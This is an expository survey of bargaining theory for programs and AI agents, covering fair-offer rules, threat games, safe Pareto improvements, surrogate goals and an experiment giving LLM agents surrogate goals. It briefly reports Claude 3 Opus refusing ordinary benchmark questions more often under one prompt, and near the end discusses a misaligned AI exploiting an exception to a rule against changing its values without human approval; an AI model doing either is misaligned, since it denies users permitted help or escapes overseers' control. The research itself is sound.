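Accepting unfair offers with some probability has the clearest advantage over flat refusal when each side thinks it deserves more than half. *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory*, another post in the series, gives an example in which two parties dividing 100 each demand 60. Scaled to a pie of 10, the responder thinks she should get 6 and the proposer 4. If he keeps 6, she accepts with a probability just under 4/6. He then expects just under 4 and she expects just under 2.67, whereas both would get nothing if each flatly refused any offer they thought unfair.

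| Each side thinks it deserves | Chance of a deal | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 92% | 4.8 | 4.43 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 67% | 4 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 43% | 3 | 1.29 | 5.71 |

Small disagreements therefore destroy little of the pie, but large ones destroy more than half of it. The responder loses more than the proposer, even though both inflate their claims equally.

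Yudkowsky's rule should also discourage people from exaggerating what they think is fair, but it does so only if the proposer's program, like the responder's, accepts a loss, however tiny, to uphold its own standard of fairness. Suppose the responder believes that 5 is fair, but her program treats 6 as fair. If the proposer offers 5 anyway, she accepts with a probability just under 4/5 and expects less than 4, so she loses more than 1 by exaggerating. But the proposer also expects slightly less than 4, and he could get exactly 4 by offering 6. A proposer who maximizes his payoff will therefore offer 6, and she will gain by exaggerating.

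Honest people can also disagree about what is fair, because there is more than one reasonable definition. Suppose two traders are dividing 10 metres of market pitch. The first could use all of it, but the second has only enough goods to fill 6 metres. Each metre is worth 1 to a trader who can use it. Nash's bargaining rule gives them 5 metres each, the same as an equal split. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which StrivingForLegibility prefers, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first trader gets 6.25 metres and the second gets 3.75. If the first trader proposes this split to a program that considers 5 each fair, the program accepts with a probability just under 80%, and the traders lose about a fifth of the pitch's value on average.

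A reader of *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* objected that fairness has no agreed definition outside such simple cases. For example, if a company dismisses one worker and asks the others to do more, its owners and some customers gain, while other customers and most of the workers lose. StrivingForLegibility replied that societies already use many standards of fairness in different places and areas of life, and that Yudkowsky's rule works fairly well even if the parties use different ones. This is true when the standards differ slightly. Negotiations over many issues leave room for larger differences, and the table shows how quickly losses grow as the differences widen.

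The same reader thought the series left out power, because its examples give both sides the means to enforce a fair result. StrivingForLegibility conceded that a selfish person who alone decides how to divide 100 will take all of it. The hope is that even selfish people will find it worthwhile to set up enforcement, as they do with laws. This is most plausible when everyone has something to fear from everyone else, and a party already strong enough to dictate terms has the least to gain from enforcement.

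### Which threats to make and which to resist

Refusing an unfair offer is sometimes a threat in the usual sense, because it leaves both sides worse off and makes sense only as a way to influence the proposer. *Delegative Decision Theory* accepts this and holds that programs should make such threats but resist others, including blackmail.

The first question about a threat is whether the other party would carry it out even if doing so influenced nobody. If so, it is best to treat the threat as a fact and respond sensibly, as with a lender who will repossess a house to recover a debt. A government that exiles murderers to protect everyone else also has a reason to do so after the crime, and such penalties count as legitimate in the series. By the same test, it is best to yield to a party that can take what it wants without losing anything, even if its demands are unjust.

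Other threats depend on the target's response. Suppose the stallholder's rival demands 3 and says that he will otherwise start a price war, which would cost her 5 and him 1. If she pays with probability p, his expected gain is 3p − (1 − p), so the threat is worth making only if p is above 1/4. A program that pays less than a quarter of the time removes his reason to threaten her. If she doesn't know what the price war would cost him, she can't calculate this limit, so never paying is the safer way to deter him.

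The same calculation applies to Chicken. If the drivers think a payoff of 2 each is fair and one of them locks his steering wheel, the other should swerve with a probability just under 2/3. The committed driver gets 3 if the other swerves and 0 if they crash, so his expected payoff is slightly less than 2.

StrivingForLegibility separates the stallholder's refusals from her rival's blackmail by looking at where the other side's best response would lead. The best response to the fair-offer rule is to offer half, while the best response to a rival who will certainly start a price war is to pay him. A program should choose policies for which the other side's best response leads to outcomes that are good for everyone according to the program's ranking. The distinction therefore depends on the ranking. Someone who sincerely believes that he deserves 7 out of 10 will regard a responder who holds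 out for 5 as a blackmailer.

The series also limits the penalties a program may impose. *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* recommends making wrongdoers repair the harm they have done and rejects hurting them for its own sake. Suppose someone gains $100,000 in a way that makes another person lose $20,000, and the two had no chance to negotiate first. The one who gained should repay the $20,000 and half of the remaining $80,000, which leaves both $40,000 better off. A reader pointed out that repayment is too weak a penalty when most offenders escape. If the police catch one thief in ten and thieves only have to return what they stole, theft is still very profitable on average. Another reader asked whether a business owed anything to a competitor that lost customers to it. StrivingForLegibility thought that no change was needed when competition gave good results, so the parties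 need rules about what counts as a wrong before they can calculate any debts.

### Nash's threats

Threats can change a bargain even if everyone is rational and no threat is carried out. Nash showed how in a 1953 extension of his bargaining model. Each side first announces a binding threat, and then both state their demands. If the demands are compatible, each side gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both carry out their threats. The threats therefore set the disagreement point, which is the outcome if there is no deal, and the parties settle on the bargain that Nash's earlier rule selects for that point.

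When two parties are dividing 10 units of money, and d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs without a deal, the first gets

(10 + d₁ − d₂)/2.

Each side therefore wants a threat that maximizes its own payoff minus the other's. It can gain from a threat that would hurt itself, as long as the threat would hurt the other side more.

Suppose the stallholder and her rival can gain 10 by sharing a delivery van. If they fail to agree, the rival can start his price war, which costs her 5 and him 1. She can start one that costs her 2 and him 3. The table shows their payoffs without a deal, then how they would divide the 10, with the stallholder's figure first.

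| | Rival threatens nothing | Rival threatens a price war |
|---|---|---|
| Stallholder threatens nothing | 0, 0: split 5 to 5 | −5, −1: split 3 to 7 |
| Stallholder threatens a price war | −2, −3: split 5.5 to 4.5 | −7, −4: split 3.5 to 6.5 |

By threatening a price war, the stallholder raises her share by 0.5 and her rival raises his by 2, whatever the other does. Both therefore make the threat, the price war never happens, and he gets 6.5.

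Under the fair-offer rule, the stallholder's program would ignore the threats and treat 5 each as fair. One discussion in the series suggests taking as the baseline what the programs would do if they could not read each other's code, and never agreeing to anything worse. If the rival knows this in advance, he gains nothing by threatening her. But suppose he has already bound himself to start a price war unless he gets 7, and she has made no threat. To keep his expected payoff below 5, she must accept with a probability p such that

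7p − (1 − p) < 5,

which means that p must be below 3/4. She then expects at most 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1, compared with 3 if she simply gave in. The rule gets her 5 against a rival who responds to it and only about 1 against one who doesn't, so it is worth adopting over giving in if she thinks at least half of her rivals would respond.

Nash avoids this difficulty by assuming that both sides see the threats before they make their demands, and that neither can commit to ignoring them. In his model, a threat always works to some extent. In the series, a program can move first by committing to ignore threats. The two theories differ in who commits to what, and neither explains why the parties would have to commit in that order.

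### When both sides commit

A stallholder who never gives in to threats wants her rival to notice this and stop making them, but a rival who always carries out his threats likewise wants her to notice this and pay. As in the game of Chicken, being unresponsive helps only if the other side is responsive.

In the price-war example, the rival should bind himself to the threat if he thinks more than a quarter of stallholders would pay. If the stallholder always pays, every rival will threaten her and she will lose 3 each time. If she never pays, she will lose 5 to each rival who can't be deterred and nothing to the rest, so refusing is better for her if more than 40% of rivals can be deterred. If each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is responsive, he binds himself to the threat, she binds herself to refusing, and the price war goes ahead.

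Neither of them has made a mistake in reasoning. DiGiovanni's essays for the Center on Long-Term Risk, including *Taboo "equilibrium"*, distinguish between what is best before an agent knows whom it will face and what turns out to be best afterwards. A commitment can be the right choice beforehand and still lead to disaster. More intelligence would not necessarily prevent this, because each party might still have to choose its program before learning the other's.

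DiGiovanni describes bargaining between AI systems as an exchange in which each side credibly states what it demands or offers and what it will do if they fail to agree. Each system brings a program that takes the other's program as an input, so it can make conditional commitments instead of having to choose between fixing a rigid demand and yielding to whoever commits first. Each can also decide beforehand whether to learn the other's commitments. For example, if a stallholder visibly refuses to open her rival's letters, the rival gains little by putting a threat in one, but she will also miss his reasonable offers.

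Conditional commitments make a clash less likely but do not rule it out, as in the earlier example of two principals whose assistants never agreed on a meeting time.

Nobody has established whether the side that makes threats or the side that resists them has the advantage overall. Potential victims could cooperate, since each of them benefits when the others make threats unprofitable, but other factors might favour the side that makes threats.

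A party can also disguise its threat as an obstacle that cannot respond to what others do. A driver swerves to avoid a boulder because it will stay in the road whatever she does. The rival could try to create the same effect by sending an employee with a fixed demand and no authority to discuss it, just as some companies have staff who can only turn complaints away. The usual reply is that the stallholder should ask who put the obstacle there and why. If somebody arranged it to make her give in, she should treat it as that person's threat. This advice is sound if she knows how the obstacle got there, but a clever opponent will try to hide that.

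Defenders of this approach often appeal to Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. An updateless agent chooses the best policy for all the situations it might face, then follows it even where another action would have a better outcome. This explains how an agent could refuse an unfair offer or a blackmailer's demand. The theory doesn't establish that refusing is the best policy, since that depends on other agents' policies, and a blackmailer may be updateless too. Nobody has yet formulated a version of the theory from which one can prove that ideal agents refuse threats, and some of its supporters describe this as an open problem.

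### Networks of imagined negotiations

The last posts in the series propose settling disputes in stages. The programs work out what the result of a mechanism such as a negotiation, vote or auction would be, then act as if it had taken place. StrivingForLegibility calls this a counterfactual mechanism.

*To Boldly Code* tells a story about two such programs, AliceBot and BobBot, whose designers can't communicate. AliceBot simulates a negotiation between a copy of itself and a copy of BobBot. BobBot first simulates a different mechanism that Bob had in mind, but the copy of AliceBot returns an error because the real AliceBot would ignore the result. BobBot then analyses AliceBot's code to find the negotiation AliceBot relies on, and joins that one. Before honouring an agreement, BobBot checks that AliceBot gave its copy all the relevant information, that AliceBot will keep its side, and that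 the agreement is fair by Bob's standard.

By Bob's standard, Alice should get only 48 out of 100. Under Alice's protocol, any limit BobBot puts on Alice's gains also limits Bob's. Both programs also subtract a small penalty, so each side gets 47.98 and together they get about 96% of the available total. Under the ordinary fair-offer rule, Bob would propose 52 for himself and Alice would accept with a probability just under 50/52, giving him almost 50 and her about 46. Alice's protocol therefore gives Bob a stronger reason to moderate his claim, because he shares the loss.

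A network joins several mechanisms. Each one produces a joint commitment, meaning a set of combined policies from which the programs promise to choose, and the next mechanism narrows that set. Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma had a third action that ruined both players, making nine combinations of actions. A first agreement to give up the ruinous action would leave four, and a second agreement to cooperate would leave one. If the second negotiation failed, the first agreement would still protect both players from ruin.

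*Counterfactual Mechanism Networks* recommends starting with agreements that limit destructive conflict and adding trade and other matters later. A program might require several earlier agreements before it negotiates, or any one from a list of alternatives. The post compares this list to the encryption methods a web browser offers a server, which chooses one. The requirements should not be circular, or the agreements might have to wait for each other.

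The post also gives a reason not to use the fair-offer rule everywhere. If refusing an unfair peace treaty 4% of the time means going to war 4% of the time, it may be better to accept the treaty and recover the loss later, for example by demanding more in a trade agreement. This works only if the opponent will still want something later.

A further difficulty, in the example of the stallholder's van, is that her rival may refuse to give up price wars in the first layer of the network. With no threats left, the disagreement point would be 0 for both sides, and they would split the 10 equally. The rival gets 6.5 under Nash's rule if both can threaten a price war, so he would lose 1.5 by agreeing. If he expects threats to affect the later bargain, he has no reason to sign unless she compensates him for giving them up. The first layer would then reproduce the unequal bargain it was supposed to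 prevent.

The proposal is a sketch with no theorem. StrivingForLegibility defines commitments precisely enough, as sets of permitted policies, and combining two commitments clearly leaves only the policies that both allow. But the posts don't prove that a network will reach an agreement, that no party can gain by designing its mechanisms differently, or that the order of negotiations doesn't favour one side. The AliceBot story doesn't specify the underlying game or Bob's standard of fairness, so the 96% is illustrative, not calculated. By contrast, Barasz and colleagues proved that their FairBots cooperate.

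The amount of computation is another obstacle. A program that must choose yes or no in each of ten situations has 1,024 possible policies, and two such programs have about a million combinations. With twenty situations, they have about a trillion. StrivingForLegibility acknowledges that searching every combination is usually impossible and hopes that each mechanism will discard large groups of bad ones at once. The problem is worse when the programs' designers can't communicate, because the programs can't divide the search and each has to repeat the other's work.

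## Instructions that make failed bargaining less costly

All the bargaining methods described so far leave some chance that the parties will hold firm to incompatible demands. The parties can also leave their demands unchanged and make such a conflict less harmful. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) asked how principals could do this when they delegate the bargaining to agents and cannot predict how the agents will play. They call new instructions a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) if no principal is worse off than under the old instructions, whatever the agents would have done.

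### Two countries and a desert

In the main example, geologists find oil in a desert between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or refrain, and whether to raise an army. If both commissions raise armies and demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

| | Bobbesia demands, armed | Bobbesia refrains, armed | Bobbesia demands, unarmed | Bobbesia refrains, unarmed |
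|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands, armed | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Aliceland refrains, armed | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Aliceland demands, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country with an army can invade one without, so each commission does better with an army whatever the other does. That leaves the four outcomes in the top left corner, which form a game of Chicken. The parliaments trust their commissions to play it as well as anyone could, but both commissions might still demand the desert.

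If each parliament expects its own commission to win the desert and get 2, the parliaments won't find a compromise beforehand that satisfies both, because no outcome gives the two countries more than 2 in total.

Oesterheld and Conitzer have each parliament change its instructions in two ways. It forbids its commission to raise an army, and it tells the commission to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The parliament could, for instance, pay the commission according to this table:

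| | Bobbesia demands, unarmed | Bobbesia refrains, unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands, unarmed | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains, unarmed | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The commissions now face the same numbers as in the armed game, so they should make the same demands. But the countries actually get 1 each when both demand the desert without armies. If the commissions would have gone to war, each country gains 4, and in the other three cases each gets what it would have got before.

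The parliaments can see this without knowing how likely a war was. If the commissions play the mixed equilibrium, for example, each demands the desert a quarter of the time and war breaks out one time in sixteen. The new instructions then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

Each parliament has to make its new instructions conditional on the other's. Otherwise, Bobbesia could send an army against Aliceland's unarmed commission and get 5. Programs that read each other's code can make this commitment, and Oesterheld and Conitzer show that such a pair of instructions can be a program equilibrium.

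### What the argument assumes

The argument needs two assumptions about the agents. The first is that they never choose a dominated action and would play the same way if such actions did not exist. This lets us drop the unarmed actions from the original game.

The second is that agents play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure, or are isomorphic, if we can pair up their actions so that each player's payoffs in one game are a positive multiple of that player's payoffs in the other, plus a constant. Rescaling payoffs this way gives the agents no reason to act differently.

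Neither assumption specifies how the agents will play any single game, so people who disagree about that can still accept both assumptions. The second assumption could fail if the agents coordinate using something other than the payoffs. For instance, if Bobbesia's commission would back down because Aliceland has the more famous army, it may not back down when neither side has an army.

The agents also need to be loyal. In the 2022 journal version of *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, the agents pursue whatever goals the principals give them. Oesterheld and Conitzer contrast this with the theory of caps and contracts, which deals with agents who have interests of their own.

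Finding an SPI can be hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, under the two assumptions, deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the game's size. If the principals can invent new actions for their agents and attach any attainable payoffs to them, an algorithm can find an SPI in polynomial time.

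*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) extends the idea to anyone who chooses a game for others to play, such as an auction designer. The designer reasons in small steps. For example, if people would play game A like game B and game B like game C, they would play A like C. The paper proves that under assumptions like the two above, such steps are enough to derive every safe improvement the assumptions imply.

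### Surrogate goals

Sometimes one side can create an SPI by changing only its own agent. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two owners each deploy a robot, and the robots share a resource. The second robot guards the resource because the first would otherwise steal it, and the guarding slows both robots down. The first owner can forbid its robot to steal and adjust the robot's goals so that its choice between projects has the same structure as before. The second robot then has no reason to guard the resource, and both owners gain.

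The best-known one-sided proposal is the surrogate goal, an extra goal that a principal gives an agent so that threats target something the principal does not care about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. The term comes from a 2017 post by Baumann, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which compares the extra goal to a honeypot.

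Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. A competitor, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can tell his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent gives in, she gets what she wanted. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100, as she would have by buying the advertisements, but Bob's business is unharmed.

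The stallholder's rival demands 3 and threatens a price war that would cost her 5 and him 1. Suppose her program gives in to such threats 40% of the time. The rival then expects to gain 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 by making the threat, and she expects to lose 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. If her program responds the same way to a threat to burn 1 of his own money, he still expects to gain 0.6 by making that threat instead, but she expects to lose only 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

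She could also instruct her program never to give in, but her rival would then lose his expected gain and have a reason to commit himself first. Surrogate goals leave him as well off as before. They also don't require her to work out who has the stronger bargaining position, which she would have to do if she offered him a fixed sum to leave her alone.

When both threats cost the rival the same, he has no reason to prefer the harmless one. She could make her program slightly less likely to give in to real threats, but a rival who had not heard of the surrogate goal would then face a program that gives in less often than she intended. She could instead make the harmless threat slightly cheaper for him. If her program responds to the burning of 0.9 as it would to a price war, he expects 0.66 from the harmless threat and 0.6 from the real one, so he chooses the harmless one.

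### When each side would agree

Everyone gains if everyone adopts an SPI, but each party may still have reasons not to adopt one. A party might fear that the others will bargain harder once they know a clash would do little damage, or the parties might insist on different SPIs. An SPI also improves only on some default, and as Oesterheld has pointed out, a party might prefer a strategy that is neither the default nor its improved version.

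DiGiovanni and colleagues address these worries by letting the principals start from any programs they like and giving them beliefs about each other's programs. In their example of the two AI assistants, each principal sent a program that always named that principal's favourite slot, so the principals never met. Each could instead add a clause to take slot 3 if the other program has a matching clause and the two programs name different slots. Both principals would then get 1 instead of nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues call a program with such a clause a renegotiation program.

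No principal loses by adding such a clause, under the main assumption that each principal is certain that others will not punish a program for being willing to renegotiate. The clause changes nothing if the other program lacks a matching one, and otherwise it can only improve the result. To conclude that principals will use these programs, DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that an indifferent principal chooses to renegotiate.

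The programs still have to name the same fallback, which recreates the bargaining problem on a smaller scale. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of it by having each program list the fallbacks it would accept. Each program's list may depend on how the other program draws up its own. If the lists overlap, an agreed rule picks a Pareto optimal outcome from the overlap.

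They use this method to prove a minimum payoff guarantee for each player. A player's minimum is what they would get in the Pareto optimal outcome that is worst for them. Under the paper's assumptions about beliefs, every player weakly prefers to use a program that helps secure at least this minimum for each player. If all players use such programs, none gets less than their own minimum.

The guarantee can be modest. In the meeting example, each principal's worst Pareto optimal payoff is 1, so slot 3 just meets the guarantee. But suppose two parties are dividing 10, and each loses 4 if they fail to agree. Every split of the 10 is Pareto optimal, including those that give one party everything, so the guaranteed payoff is only 0. The parties avoid losing 4 each, but they may still leave the 10 undivided. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that no stronger guarantee holds in general, because under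 some beliefs that fit their assumptions, the players get no more than the guaranteed payoff.

A more generous fallback would reward stubbornness. If each party got a fallback of 3 after a clash, a party who would otherwise have settled for 2 could gain by provoking one. A fallback of 0 doesn't create this incentive, because he could get 0 by giving in completely.

In a 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems, identified a weakness in this argument. The published program offers the fallback to any program that renegotiates in the same general way, including one that has become more demanding. An opponent therefore has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively, which undermines the assumption that nobody will punish the offer. Withdrawing the fallback from opponents who bargain harder because of it should fix the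 problem, but the center has not yet confirmed this. It also wants to know whether the results hold if one side commits first, since DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the principals choose their programs independently.

### Keeping the demands unchanged

An SPI is "safe" relative to what would have happened without it, so the agents must keep making the demands they would have made. In the desert game, the commissions do this only because their instructions make them treat a harmless clash as a war. A commission that looked at the countries' real payoffs would demand the desert every time, since it would get 1 instead of 0 if the other side also demanded it, and 2 instead of 1 if the other side refrained. Both countries would then get 1. If Aliceland would have won the desert under the old instructions, it would now get 1 instead of 2.

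The principals can cause the same problem when they choose their delegates. A parliament that no longer fears war may appoint a bolder commission, just as principals in Segendorff's model appoint negotiators with extreme tastes. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard and expects the other side to refuse an SPI that encourages higher demands.

The center proposes two tests for whether demands have stayed the same. An agent passes the first, participation independence, if it makes the same demands whether or not the other side accepts the SPI. It passes the second, foreknowledge independence, if it makes the demands it would have made had it known in advance that the other side would decline. Suppose an agent demands 60% of a pie because it expects a clash to do little harm. If it still demands 60% when the other side declines, it passes the first test. But if it would have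 demanded only 50% had it expected a refusal, it fails the second. In that case, the prospect of an SPI has made a real conflict more likely.

It is unclear which test the other side would apply. The second test is harder to meet because it covers every decision a principal makes while expecting the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) to work. For surrogate goals, one remedy is to give the agent the surrogate goal before letting it set the demands, so that it will want to avoid the threats its demands provoke. If the stallholder sets the demands herself and adds the surrogate goal later, she chooses them knowing that the threats cannot hurt her.

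To protect against misalignment, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. But the center points out that this would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency that left nobody able to approve it. It suggests an exception for that case, though a misaligned system could try to exploit any exception.

### Replacing changed goals with checkable promises

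A surrogate goal works only if the other side believes that the agent really has it. If Alice suspects that Bob's agent would ignore a threat to burn money, she will threaten to buy advertisements instead. Checking an agent's goals requires closely examining how it makes decisions, which may be possible for software but not for a commission of people.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, avoid this by using only promises that others can check afterwards. The players first play a token game, in which they each privately write an action on a piece of paper and then reveal the papers together. The writing has no effect of its own, but the players have promised to carry out a particular outcome of the real game for each pair of papers. Nobody needs new preferences, and the players don't need agents.

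In one example, two countries dispute a newly ice-free seaway. If one sends its navy and the other only makes an announcement, the winner gets 5 and the loser 0. In the token game, each payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2, so the winner still gets 5 but the loser gets 2. The extra payoff comes from options the countries would not use by default, such as letting one of them control the whole seaway, which is worth more in total. To give the winner 5 and the loser 2, they use a lottery in which the winner gets the whole seaway two times out of three.

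The paper also considers promises not to use certain actions. Deciding whether a game has an SPI of this kind is NP-complete, while the corresponding problem for token games that use lotteries can be solved in polynomial time.

A follow-up paper adds payments between the players. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate them with a version of Chicken in which the second driver can also concede:

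| | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves | Second driver concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driver dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| First driver swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The second driver always does better by swerving than by conceding, so conceding plays no part in the default game. But it gives the drivers 8 in total, more than any other outcome, and they can use it to carry out the results of a token game:

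| | Second driver writes "dare" | Second driver writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| First driver writes "dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| First driver writes "swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5, so the token game has the same structure as the original game without conceding. A clash that gave each driver −9 now gives each −2, and neither does worse in any other outcome.

The drivers can produce these payoffs with side payments and a lottery. Unless both write "dare", the second driver concedes and the first pays the second. If only the first writes "dare", the payment is 3, which leaves the first with 5 and the second with 3. The payment is 5 if only the second writes "dare" and 4 if both write "swerve". If both write "dare", they use a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, for an average payoff of −2 each.

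Crashing on purpose after a clash of tokens makes the token game match the original, even though the drivers could always share the 8. If a clash did no damage, they would have less reason to write "swerve". In the mixed equilibrium of both games, each driver dares one time in six, but the average payoff rises from 2.67 each in the original to 3.83 each in the token game.

### Selling the savings to an outsider

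Payments between the drivers do not help in ordinary Chicken with the same payoffs and no option to concede. Every outcome except a crash already has the highest possible total payoff, 6, so the drivers have no extra gain to share. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose bringing in an outside bettor.

The drivers promise never to crash for real. If both write "dare", they carry out an outcome worth 6 in total, but each must still end up with −9 to preserve the structure of the game, so they have 24 to give away. Before playing, they sell the right to receive this money. A buyer who thinks that each driver dares one time in six expects to get 24/36, or 0.67, and might pay that much. The drivers split the price equally whatever they write. If the buyer's estimate is right, their average total rises from 5.33 to 6, the highest average possible.

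The sale must not change how the drivers play. The buyer must have no influence on them, since he profits if they clash. The drivers also keep the price sealed until they have turned over their papers, so that neither can infer from it how the other is likely to play. The buyer takes an ordinary gamble, so this arrangement is an SPI for the drivers but not for him. With a suitable buyer, it works in almost any game in which the players' interests are not completely opposed.

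### How often improvements exist

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested how often SPIs exist in random two-player games. They generated 50,000 games of each size from three to nine actions per player, with payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the table, a single agreed outcome counts as an SPI only if it is at least as good for both players as every possible default outcome.

| Method | Some SPI exists | Both players can gain |
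|---|---|---|
| Single agreed outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Single agreed outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Changed instructions to agents | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Changed instructions, with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game, with money burning | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

In money burning, players promise to destroy some of their own payoff. This can help because a token game must keep the structure of the original game, and sometimes the only way to give one player more would give the other too much.

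Token games with payments do far better than any other method, but in about 71% of the games where they work, only one player can gain. The other player loses nothing but has no reason to help set up the arrangement. When we count only games in which both can gain, their lead over changed instructions with payments is small.

Payments also give the players more to disagree about. With changed instructions and no payments, the two players nearly always prefer the same SPI when both can gain. With token games and payments, they prefer different SPIs in 63% of the games where both can gain. The original method from the desert game, used without payments or burning, applies less often than token games but leads to fewer disputes when it does apply.

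As with the random delegation games described earlier, these percentages may not carry over to real disputes. Most of the methods rely on dominated actions, which large random games rarely have. People in real conflicts, however, often have options that they would never use alone but could use as part of an agreement.

### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether a language model could treat a harmless threat exactly as it would the real one. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. Each includes three possible threats: a normal one, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless one, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory.

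They compared four methods:

- A prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trains the model on examples so that it responds to threats to burn money as it did to the normal threats.
- A three-step procedure has the model check for a threat to burn money, translate it into the corresponding normal threat, and respond to the translation. Each step takes place in a separate conversation.
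- The same procedure uses a model fine-tuned for the translation step.

The procedure uses separate conversations because a model may be less likely to give in to a threat if the conversation shows that the threat is harmless. In the last step, the conversation contains only a normal threat, so that information can't affect the model's answer.

The main test used 20 answers to each threat. It compared how often the original model gave in to each normal threat with how often the modified model gave in to the matching threat to burn money. Fine-tuning produced the closest match, followed closely by the three-step procedure. The plain prompt did much worse, and this ranking was the same for all the models tested.

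The researchers also tested for side effects. They used 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, because a surrogate goal should not make an agent try to prevent money from burning when there is no threat. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points, and the prompt alone changed them by just over 5 points when the models reasoned before answering and by more than 10 when they didn't. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The prompt alone did not reduce GPT-4's scores, but it sharply reduced Claude 3 Opus's scores on some of these tests, mostly because the model refused to answer more often. Overall, the three-step procedure performed best.

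The paper appeared in April 2026, but it tested much older models: versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from November 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from early 2024. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024. This model refused so many translations in the three-step procedure that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results. More recent models would probably follow the steps more reliably. Reasoning about the idea may be harder for them, since the Center on Long-Term Risk reported in 2026 that current models were mostly poor at it, even with plenty of background material.

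The experiment also made the task easier than it would be in practice. Some models tended never to give in, which would have made a surrogate goal trivial to imitate, and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to normal ones, so the researchers wrote their prompts to discourage both habits. The models could only give in or refuse, and every harmless threat had an obvious real counterpart. If Bob could also answer hostile advertisements with his own campaign, it would be unclear how his agent should respond to a threat to burn money. No one in the experiment chose which threat to make, so it shows that an agent can respond as intended, but not that Alice would believe it and change her threat.

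### Whether threats would become more common

Carrying out a harmless threat may cost a trader less than carrying out a harmful one, because customers might boycott him for starting a price war but are unlikely to care if he burns his own money. A surrogate goal could therefore attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made, and the stallholder would still lose whatever her program conceded.

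Suppose her program gives in 20% of the time when a rival demands 3. A rival who would lose 1 in a price war expects 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 from threatening one, so he doesn't. If her program gives in just as often when he threatens to burn 0.5 of his own money, he expects 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, so he makes that threat and she loses 0.6 on average.

The cost of a price war differs between rivals, and each knows his own better than she does, so it is hard for her to require him to burn as much as the war would cost him. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, identifies such private information as a key obstacle. In a later paper, *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019), he examines the conflict it creates between keeping threats no more attractive than before and making sure that they fall on the surrogate goal.

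Suppose that a price war costs some of her rivals only 0.6, perhaps because they have loyal customers. These rivals expect to gain 0.12 from threatening one, so they would threaten her even without a surrogate goal. If she requires them to burn 1, they keep threatening a price war, and each of these rivals costs her 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.6 on average. If she requires only 0.5, they switch to the harmless threat and cost her 0.6 each, but the rivals who would otherwise have left her alone also make that threat and cost her the same amount. Requiring 0.5 is better for her if more than about 13% of her rivals would lose only 0.6 in a price war.
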